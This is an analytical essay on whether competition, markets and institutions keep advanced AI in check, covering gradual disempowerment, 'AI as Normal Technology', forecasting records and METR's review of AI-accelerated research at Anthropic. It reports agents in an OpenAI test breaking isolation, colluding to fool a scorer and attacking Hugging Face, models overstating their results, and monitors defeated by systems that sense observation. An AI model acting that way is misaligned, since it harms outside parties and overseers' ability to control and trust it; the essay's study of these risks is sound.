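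He argues that competition already erodes safety, and compares generations of AI as evidence. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and could have beaten Deep Blue easily, but its reasoning was much harder to follow. Language models later picked up abilities that their developers had not foreseen. This history shows that developers will accept less understanding in return for better performance, but it doesn't show that their systems became selfish. Another of his examples suggests that competition can favour safety. Internet Explorer lost its users partly because of its reputation for being unstable and vulnerable to attack, so selection favoured safer browsers once users could notice the difference.

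Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may meet the three conditions. But they point out that dog breeding meets them too, and breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs by killing aggressive ones or stopping them from reproducing. People likewise decide which AI systems to develop and release; GPT-4 did not compete in the wild and copy itself to produce GPT-5. Hendrycks treats natural and artificial selection alike on the grounds that the distinction has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that it is crucial for predicting which traits will spread. They add that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army could select it for killing, and that AI systems that copied themselves without human supervision would be a grave danger.

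Dog breeding is a good answer to the claim that selection by itself makes AI selfish, but it is less reassuring about traits the breeder can't see. Breeders can see when a dog bites, but people who reward an AI system for useful answers are, as Hendrycks points out, really rewarding answers that *look* useful to them. Boudry and Friederich respond that a system which hid its selfishness would have to be selfish already, so selection would not explain how it became selfish. That is a fair point about scheming machines, but a model can learn to flatter its users without being selfish, and then their choices are a poor guide to what is good for them.

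Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* introduces an October 2025 paper by Batu El and James Zou on language models that compete for audiences in settings such as advertising and election campaigns. El and Zou call the result "emergent misalignment", which suggests that competing for people's approval can make a model worse for those people.

Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to protect itself. Boudry and Friederich set this argument aside because it does not rely on selection. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry wrote that the argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are related.

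### Institutions that need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make an argument that would hold even if no AI system ever became selfish. They begin by observing that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But the systems also rely on people to do the work, and Kulveit and colleagues think this reliance matters more. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people.

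Pay for work has made up about 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. If AI can do nearly all intellectual work better and more cheaply, the money will by default stop going to workers, and strikes will no longer hurt firms that can replace the strikers. Firms will also drop close human oversight to keep up with rivals, as Bengio and colleagues had warned. People will stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take, which will make it harder to return to human labour.

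Culture has also depended on people, because ideas needed someone to believe them and pass them on. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage it could do. AI systems can now write, recommend and absorb ideas, so an idea might spread because it suits AI.

Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in early 2023 sometimes called itself Sydney and behaved emotionally and manipulatively. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and this writing ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make Llama 3.1, a model from another company, behave like Sydney. The harm was slight, and people did much of the spreading. The case shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass between AI systems through public writing, but not yet that it can keep spreading without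 human interest.

States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. If AI systems do the surveillance, policing and fighting, fewer people will be in a position to refuse. A government could also use AI to predict a protest and break it up before it had any effect.

### A state that no longer lives on wages

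Suppose a government collects 100 units of tax, 80 from people's work and 20 from other sources. If it neglects its schools and people's earnings fall by a quarter, it loses 20 units, a fifth of its revenue. It therefore has a reason to educate its citizens even if it cares nothing for their welfare. Now suppose AI does most of the work, and the government collects 190 units from AI companies and 10 from people's work. Its revenue has doubled, and the same neglect costs it 2.5 units, just over 1 per cent of the total.

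The figures are invented, but oil states are a precedent. Kulveit and colleagues cite research on these "rentier states", whose governments can act more independently of their citizens because they don't need to tax them, and can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. This is only a tendency. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive oil wealth. However, Norway still needed people to staff its courts, hospitals and army, and the argument is about a state that would not.

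The government could respond by taxing the AI companies and sharing out the money, and citizens might live well on it. But they would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on taxing their earnings. It would be losing its reasons to serve them just as they needed it to protect them from changes in the economy.

Influence can also spread from the economy to government and culture. Companies that profit from replacing workers with AI can lobby for laws that allow it, and advertise until the public finds it normal. The profits then pay for more lobbying. Tobacco companies spent money for decades to influence both politicians and public opinion. A government could try to protect culture by controlling what AI systems may say, but that would give it more power over what its citizens hear.

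A single country that kept people in charge might protect its citizens for a while. But if that made it poorer than its neighbours, the most powerful countries would be those where people had the least control. Kulveit and colleagues therefore see limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps unless countries agree on them.

### Growing richer while losing influence

Nobody has to become poorer in the early stages. In a hypothetical economy, people direct 95 per cent of activity and AI systems direct 5 per cent. If the human-directed part grows by 3 per cent a year and the AI-directed part by 10 per cent, AI will direct half the economy after about 45 years. By then the human-directed part will be almost four times its original size. These growth rates are also invented, but the example shows that rising living standards would not prove that people were still in control.

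Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction. That would also require property law, welfare payments and public protest to fail. In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked for more concrete scenarios and empirical claims, and the paper needs them most on this point.

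### Delegation under pressure

*What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), describes what the handover might be like for the people involved. Aguirre, who organised the 2023 pause letter, writes that students already feel pressure to use AI because other students do, and that programmers fear that rivals who use it will undercut them. He then imagines a chief executive who gets an AI adviser because her competitors have advisers that make faster and better decisions. Its advice is repeatedly good, though she can't follow how it reaches its conclusions. She may never have made a bad decision, but eventually her job is to click "yes, go ahead".

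Aguirre is most concerned about systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous at once. Competitors want autonomy because it brings the speed that Omohundro described, and generality because a system that does only one task leaves the rest to paid staff. The same combination lets AI replace people instead of helping them. Aguirre argues that safeguards that block forbidden requests do not prevent this, because replacing workers is a permitted use that the provider profits from.

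He calls such systems "outside the Gates" and wants to keep the gates closed. His proposed limits include caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, and heavier liability for systems that combine all three properties. Such limits would keep out the most complete substitutes for people but do less about narrower systems, which could still replace people one occupation at a time.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls the same danger "value erosion". It points out that competition between firms has usually been good for people, because it lowers prices and widens choice. This could reverse once AI makes human participation unnecessary. Competition might then ensure that people hand over their roles whether or not they gain from it in the long run. Countries with few scruples about safety or the environment could also grow fastest and gain power.

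Even a gradual handover might happen too fast to correct. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI is likely to bring a century of technical progress in less than a decade, while people would think and hold elections no faster than before. It compares this to living through the last century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. But *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming that technical progress continues without interruption. A war or a financial crash could give people time to notice what they had handed over, and some economists expect firms and institutions to adopt AI slowly anyway.

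### Whether owners and voters would keep control

People who lost their jobs would still have their property and their votes. Rob Wiblin said to David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, that if people own and operate all the AI systems, the profits belong to people, who are then not disempowered in the sense of having less income. Voters can also have influence without working, since governments court pensioners even though pensioners pay little tax on wages.

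Kulveit and colleagues give a counterexample to the idea that ownership protects people. The English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The example supports their claim about relative influence better than their claim about survival, because many aristocrats stayed rich. Ownership would also do little for the many people who own almost nothing.

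For that reason, some critics expect a different outcome. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that a few people might gain extreme power, but guesses that, if developers solve the technical problem of alignment, *all* people losing power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If a few owners could still correct the AI systems, humanity would still have some control over them, even though nearly everyone else would have lost it.

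Voters could elect politicians who promised to reverse the drift, but Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to write the laws and even to tell them what the law was. Officials and soldiers have also been able to protect elections by refusing to serve a government that ignored the result. Automated police would not necessarily remove this protection, because people could design them to obey the courts rather than the president. People would have to do this while they still had the power to insist on it.

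### Whether honest AI could warn people in time

Another objection is that well-aligned AI would warn people if they were slowly losing influence. If every voter and director had an honest adviser more intelligent than any human expert, the loss should not surprise them.

People who have good advice still face pressure from rivals. Governments have had clear scientific warnings about climate change for decades and have still done less than the warnings called for. The director's adviser might tell her truthfully that handing over more decisions was bad for humanity and that her firm would fail if it alone refused. Wiblin makes the same point in his summary of the interview, writing that ordinary competition creates a race to the bottom even if each person's AI is perfectly aligned with that person.

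AI might help more by making agreements easier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how rivals could send AI delegates to negotiate. The delegates could share secrets that would weaken either rival if leaked, then forget everything except the deal. Kulveit and colleagues also want AI delegates to represent people's interests. Both sides of the debate therefore agree that aligned AI could be useful here, but they disagree about whether people would use it to restrain competition before competition took away their power to do so.

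*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent and aligned AI might decide better. The disagreement is partly about values, because someone who cares about self-government loses something even under excellent rulers. But even people who welcome the handover have a reason to keep it reversible, in case the AI turns out less aligned than they thought.

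### What could be measured

Kulveit and colleagues propose to track AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also measure how many major company decisions are made mainly by AI, how much money AI spends without supervision, and how much popular writing and entertainment it produces. For politics, they suggest measuring how complex laws have become and how large a part AI plays in making them.

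Most of these figures would measure how much people had handed over, but not whether they could take it back. Wages could also be misleading. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete.

A more direct test would be to follow firms that restore human approval of important decisions and see whether they lose customers to firms that don't. To test Hendrycks's argument, researchers could compare equally useful models and see whether the more flattering ones, or those that are harder to remove, gain users faster. Governments would provide the best evidence on *Gradual Disempowerment*. If the paper is right, governments that come to rely on taxing AI profits instead of wages should start to spend less on schooling and listen less to voters than similar governments that still rely on taxing wages. If they serve their citizens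 just as well, the paper's central mechanism is weaker than it claims.

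## 2025 to 2026: The case that markets and institutions keep AI in check

When Brown and Duguid answered Joy in 2000, they relied on courts, customers and protesters to slow a dangerous technology. In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related case about AI and explained in more detail what would slow it. Their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that people can keep control of AI without technical breakthroughs or drastic laws. By a normal technology, they mean one that can matter as much as electricity or the internet but spreads over decades, with people deciding how to use it. They consider this the most likely course of events but don't claim to be certain.

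### From a better model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technical change into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of that use through the economy. A developer can speed up invention by buying more chips, but a hospital that buys the resulting product still has to choose which tasks to hand over to it, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulators.

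Electric power took decades to pass through these stages. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had little effect on measured productivity. Factory owners who replaced steam with electricity gained little until they rebuilt their plants around production lines, and the new plants needed different ways of hiring, training and managing workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to develop more slowly wherever mistakes do serious damage. AlphaZero could teach itself chess in hours because a lost game harms nobody. Self-driving cars learn in a similar loop, since better software can drive in harder conditions and collect better data, but the loop took more than two decades because each version had to be safe enough for the road. Narayanan and Kapoor think test scores overstate how useful AI is in real work. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the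 top 10 per cent on the American bar exam, which rewards recall, but much of a lawyer's most valuable work has no single right answer.

Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power matters most for the warning. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they argue that a system needs power to do great harm, meaning access to money, machines and networks, and that people decide whether to grant it. Omohundro expected a capable machine to acquire power for itself, so he wanted to be sure of its aims, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit what it can access. They therefore mainly dispute the premise that present methods can't ensure control, though they also doubt that superintelligence, as usually described, is a coherent idea.

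*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Slow adoption protects people only from dangers that come with use. Narayanan and Kapoor think most risks are of this kind, yet OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets during a test in 2026, before any customer had adopted them. The attack also supports part of their argument, since agents that can't reach the outside world can't attack it, but the ordinary engineering meant to isolate the agents failed in that test.

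### Control as ordinary engineering

Narayanan and Kapoor think discussions of control focus too much on two extremes: training a model to have good aims and then trusting it, or having a person approve everything it does. Like Bengio and colleagues, they expect firms that require a person to approve every action to lose to less careful ones, unless the approval becomes a formality.

They prefer methods that other branches of engineering already use. Auditors can examine a system before release and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring software can alert a person only when something looks wrong, and a circuit breaker can stop the system when it passes a set limit. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets only the access its task requires. A company that lets an AI agent pay its suppliers could apply these methods without knowing anything about the agent's aims. It could give the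 agent one account, cap each payment, hold payments to new suppliers for a day, and freeze the account if spending jumps.

But a system might behave well only until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, and call it "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers already test for deception, and they can look for it inside a model or use other AI systems to catch it. A system would also have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major ones. If a robot was sent to fetch paperclips quickly and tried to steal them, its owners would switch it off and redesign it.

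That argument is a good answer to fears about a clumsy machine. It is less convincing for a system that can tell minor tasks from major ones, because good behaviour on minor tasks then proves little about behaviour on major ones. Layers of defence help only if they fail for different reasons. Three independent checks that each miss one harmful action in ten will together miss one in a thousand. But a system that has learned to recognise when it is being observed might defeat every check in the same way, and the three together could then miss as many as one in ten.

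Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. The comparison is fair, but it helps their side less than it seems to. The warning requires only that developers press on before control is proven, and control is still unproven if nobody knows whether the risk is zero. Astronomers could also wait for better measurements without increasing the danger, whereas developers who press on with AI may increase it.

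### Where races to the bottom have ended

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that companies often compete by cutting safety. American garment factories neglected fire precautions, and steamboat operators, meatpackers, mine owners and early airlines also cut safety. Customers and workers could not judge how safe products and workplaces were, and much of the cost of an accident fell on other people. Once regulation made the companies pay those costs, they no longer gained by being careless. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI races will occur in some industries but not others, and that each industry needs its own rules.

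Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and has the best safety record of the four companies they compare. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit was known for a lax attitude to safety, and Uber had to sell it. Tesla faced lawsuits and investigations, with the outcome still uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped determine how well each company did. Four companies is a small sample, and Waymo also had a rich parent, Alphabet, but Cruise's loss of its licence is a clear case of an institution punishing a careless competitor.

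In social media, by contrast, TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to respond to the possible harms. According to the essay, the difference is that people can easily trace a crash to a faulty car but struggle to trace a social problem to a feed, and researchers still disagree about how much harm feeds do. Carmakers had also had a century to develop safety standards, and in the car's early decades few people thought safety was the manufacturer's job.

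The journalist Derek Thompson, summarising Narayanan and Kapoor's view, says new technologies normally go through an early period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up. That pattern is reassuring only about dangers that people would survive and could then regulate. Rules for separate industries may also miss a fault in a general model that they all use, which could affect hospitals, banks and power companies at once. Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about races to develop models than about races to deploy them, but the warning is mainly about the companies that develop them.

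*AI as Normal Technology* argues that countries have little reason to neglect safety in order to race, since most accidents hurt the country that allowed them. It considers nuclear power, which had no arms race, a better comparison for civilian AI than nuclear weapons, which did. It leaves out military AI, and with it much of the rivalry between the United States and China. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that Edison grew rich from electricity, but every developed country ended up with it and the balance of power hardly changed. It concludes that a government can't consistently treat AI as a normal technology and also insist that whoever gets it first wins everything.

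The history of regulated industries gives reason to doubt that outside pressures make developers proceed regardless, at least where people can trace harm and the law can punish it. Neither condition clearly holds for training the most advanced models.

### Why an uncontrollable product is hard to sell

The essay's commercial argument is that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." Suppose an AI agent saves a shipping company $10 million a year, but has a 2 per cent yearly chance of making an error that costs the company $200 million. The expected loss is $4 million a year, so the company would benefit from spending $3 million a year on controls that prevent the error. An insurer that knew these odds would charge at least $4 million a year to cover the uncontrolled agent. If the loss fell on other people who could sue, a court would make the company pay. Buying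 decisions, insurance prices and legal liability would all favour the developer with the best controls.

Suppose that nine-tenths of the loss falls on people who can't prove who harmed them. The company's own expected loss is then only $0.4 million, so the controls are no longer worth $3 million to it. As in the social media case, competition for customers doesn't correct this. A company also can't pay penalties larger than what it owns. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a sufficiently large company "might take down civilization with it", and its later bankruptcy would do little to repair that harm. They propose keeping any company from becoming so large, but developing the leading models already costs more than most companies can afford.

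The essay's own account of probability implies a further weakness in insurance. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a sound estimate requires either similar past events, as with car accidents, or a precise model, as in poker, and they find neither for catastrophes caused by AI. If they are right, an insurer has no good way to price coverage for them. It might exclude catastrophes from its policies, which would stop a careful buyer, but a company not legally required to have insurance could carry on.

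Market pressure also works only if customers notice failures while there is time to respond. They punish frequent faults, but they learn too late about an agent that works well for years and fails once the company can't operate without it. With gradual disempowerment, there may never be a failure for the buyer to notice, because each purchase does save money. The commercial argument is therefore a good reason to expect everyday AI products to become more controllable, but not much reason to expect markets to prevent a large-scale loss of control.

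Besides relying on markets, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, which means preparing society to withstand attacks and accidents whatever their cause. Email filters and staff training, for example, work against fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few trusted developers. Their later essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* calls this approach brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. The essay responds to readers who accepted their economic argument but not their views on safety.

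Compromise on policy is therefore difficult. Open models help defenders find weaknesses and prevent a few companies from gaining too much power, but if some future model can't be controlled, publishing it would be disastrous. Narayanan and Kapoor admit this conflict and recommend measures that help in either case, such as better defences, incident reporting, and more expertise in government.

### The restatement of November 2026

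Nineteen months later, the two and their colleague Rishi Bommasani restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which also announced a non-profit research group. They call AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than progress in capabilities will.

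The title refers to a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's potential against how seriously they take the obstacles to it. Many AI chief executives believe that superintelligence will overcome the obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues are surprised that some of the industry's strongest critics share that belief. These critics therefore focus on slowing the growth of capabilities. Other people understand the obstacles well but treat existing professions and rules as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues want more work from people who take both the technology and the obstacles seriously.

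Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Enthusiasts say AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether trials could be made faster, perhaps by doing some of the testing on computers. They now want to speed up some institutions, which creates a difficulty for their 2025 argument that slow institutions give people time to correct mistakes. Every obstacle they remove brings the benefits forward but leaves less time for correction. They say that resilience, which they call the most neglected defence, must become central.

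Their treatment of recursive self-improvement has changed in emphasis. In the 2025 essay, they wrote that AI's part in AI research would probably grow gradually, and Narayanan said in a conversation reported by O'Reilly that even self-improving AI would not be an exception to the normal pattern. The 2026 statement makes measuring self-improvement a research priority. It describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If research consists mostly of open-ended tasks, tests with easily checked answers will make self-improvement look closer than it is.

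### Whether human-level AI is still far away

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument can hold even if AI progresses rapidly, but a more familiar kind of reassurance depends on slow progress. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington research institute Brookings, accepted that building generally intelligent systems before solving alignment would be extremely risky. But it argued that such systems were remote enough to leave plenty of time.

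According to a Brookings commentary from July 2025, larger training runs seemed to be bringing smaller improvements, and newer methods had helped mostly in science, mathematics, logic and coding, where answers are clear. In a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76 per cent thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The commentary found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician.

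Most of this is now out of date. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) describes a test in which agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, which is more than a technician's work. But Brookings was right that progress is fastest where answers are easy to check. In the same test, the agents produced no usable science, and the people who had originally studied the two questions rejected both results.

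The survey of researchers may not have been wrong either, because it asked only about scaling existing approaches, and developers have added other methods. But surveys of this kind have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts, including some he made in August 2025, with what happened.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
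|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people take | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
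| When AI would solve a problem like a Millennium problem | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | November 2026 (the Riemann hypothesis, proved after Todd wrote) |

Todd had been more optimistic about the two tests than most forecasters, but still guessed much too low. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, did worst. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, anyone who had read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

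He blames two of his own mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also forgot that on many tests a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20.

Todd is scoring forecasts he selected, and most of his examples have clear right answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* is less critical of forecasts for a single year. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. Forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skills and 12.6 points too low on a test of simple computer use, after a correction to the latter result. People may be fairly good at predicting AI progress one year ahead but much worse over several years.

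Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on three of four measures was two to three times as fast among models trained to reason at length as among earlier ones. The fourth measure showed no acceleration.

This record strengthens the premise that people can build human-level AI, and makes it unwise to rely on having decades to prepare. But Todd also confirms part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Like most forecasters, he correctly expected no large effects on national output or employment by late 2026. People use AI for 5.7 per cent of work tasks, which is more than expected, but they still do the other 94.3 per cent without it.

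### How much AI speeds up its own development

If AI is already speeding up AI research, capabilities might advance faster than forecasters expect and too fast for institutions to keep up. Anthropic let METR look for evidence of this speedup inside the company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied internal test results, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its AI for the work.

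METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test results into one score, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to tests than other companies'.

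METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the faster progress began. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year.

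AI progress at twice its old pace is not yet an intelligence explosion. If the pace stays there, three years will bring as much progress as six did before. If it also doubles every year, three years will bring as much as 14 did (2 + 4 + 8). METR had about a year of faster progress to study, which is too short to show whether Anthropic's pace is holding steady or doubling each year.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

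That last figure helps to explain how AI can write most of the code without greatly speeding up research. Suppose every change once took an engineer the same time, and the 88 per cent that engineers still steer take as long as before, while the rest take no time. Engineers could then do only about 14 per cent more work (1 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 1.14). Steering a change probably takes much less time than writing it, so the real saving should be larger. Research might still not speed up if engineers spent the saved time waiting for experiments to finish.

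A steady index does not prove that AI contributed nothing, either. If improvements are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without AI's help. On 29 November, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. This is hard to reconcile with the October report, which at least gave figures, unless the situation had changed within weeks or he was using the term loosely.

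Direct tests provide the best evidence that AI can't yet replace researchers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already had information about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent. The tests covered only one research problem, and the models might have done better on a different one.

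The failed inventions and the speed-up at Anthropic are compatible. A researcher who picks the question and checks the answer can benefit greatly from an assistant that writes and runs experiments, even if the assistant would choose badly on its own. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' distinction between checkable and open-ended tasks. People therefore still make important decisions in AI research and could use that position to slow it down. But a speed-up of this size strengthens the premise about outside pressure, since each month of delay would put a company further behind its rivals than before.

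### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company meets if it either observes or expects the speed-up. In August 2026 it reported publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR could read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

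METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In May, METR had criticised Anthropic's previous report for relying on a staff survey that provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

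METR published its findings on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It said it based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Given the timing, METR's work may have influenced the announcement, though Anthropic did not say so.

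This offers some encouragement to defenders of institutions. An evaluator with no legal powers showed that a company's public statement had been less candid than its private one, and the company made its admission in a document that securities law requires. But Anthropic had chosen to give METR access, and kept the right to remove confidential information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a responsible decision, since publishing a faster way to build AI could speed up the whole industry, but it also means that competition limited public oversight.

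Thresholds of this kind will be hard to apply even with full access. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. A regulator would have the same difficulty measuring them, and would need the figures that Anthropic kept from the public.

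## July to September 2026: AI companies' own staff and leaders call for slower progress

In July 2026, a month before METR began to measure how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement addressed to the US government. It said that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and warned that AI's capabilities might then grow faster than people could learn to understand or control them. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. IFP, a think tank in Washington, later put the number of signatories above 1,300.

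The signatories asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools a slowdown would need, because they thought the world had neither the technology nor the institutions for one. They did not ask anyone to slow down. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

Vinge had said much the same in 1993, but the signatories worked under the pressure he described and were talking about their own employers. That makes their statement better evidence about causes than the one-sentence statement of 2023, which named none. Still, signing didn't commit the companies to anything, and a company that doesn't want to slow down may find it convenient to blame its rivals. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to help establish "common knowledge" that companies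 might need to coordinate. He also wanted them to start designing ways to do so before the government got involved.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An evaluation that OpenAI started on 8 July gave people a concrete example to worry about. The company was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data to prove it had succeeded, but some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents with those tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found a way to leave messages for each other.

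*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Within hours, these agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any of their tasks. But they expected the scoring program to read the record of their work and fail any agent that had not found its answer in the intended way. So they set up large joint projects to fool the scorer, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched on this check, so the agents could have just submitted their answers.

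The incident showed several weaknesses in control. The isolation failed, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI companies could no longer guarantee to contain their agents during tests. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. They also shared what they learned, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Defences that might stop one agent are weaker against hundreds that can probe them and pool the results.

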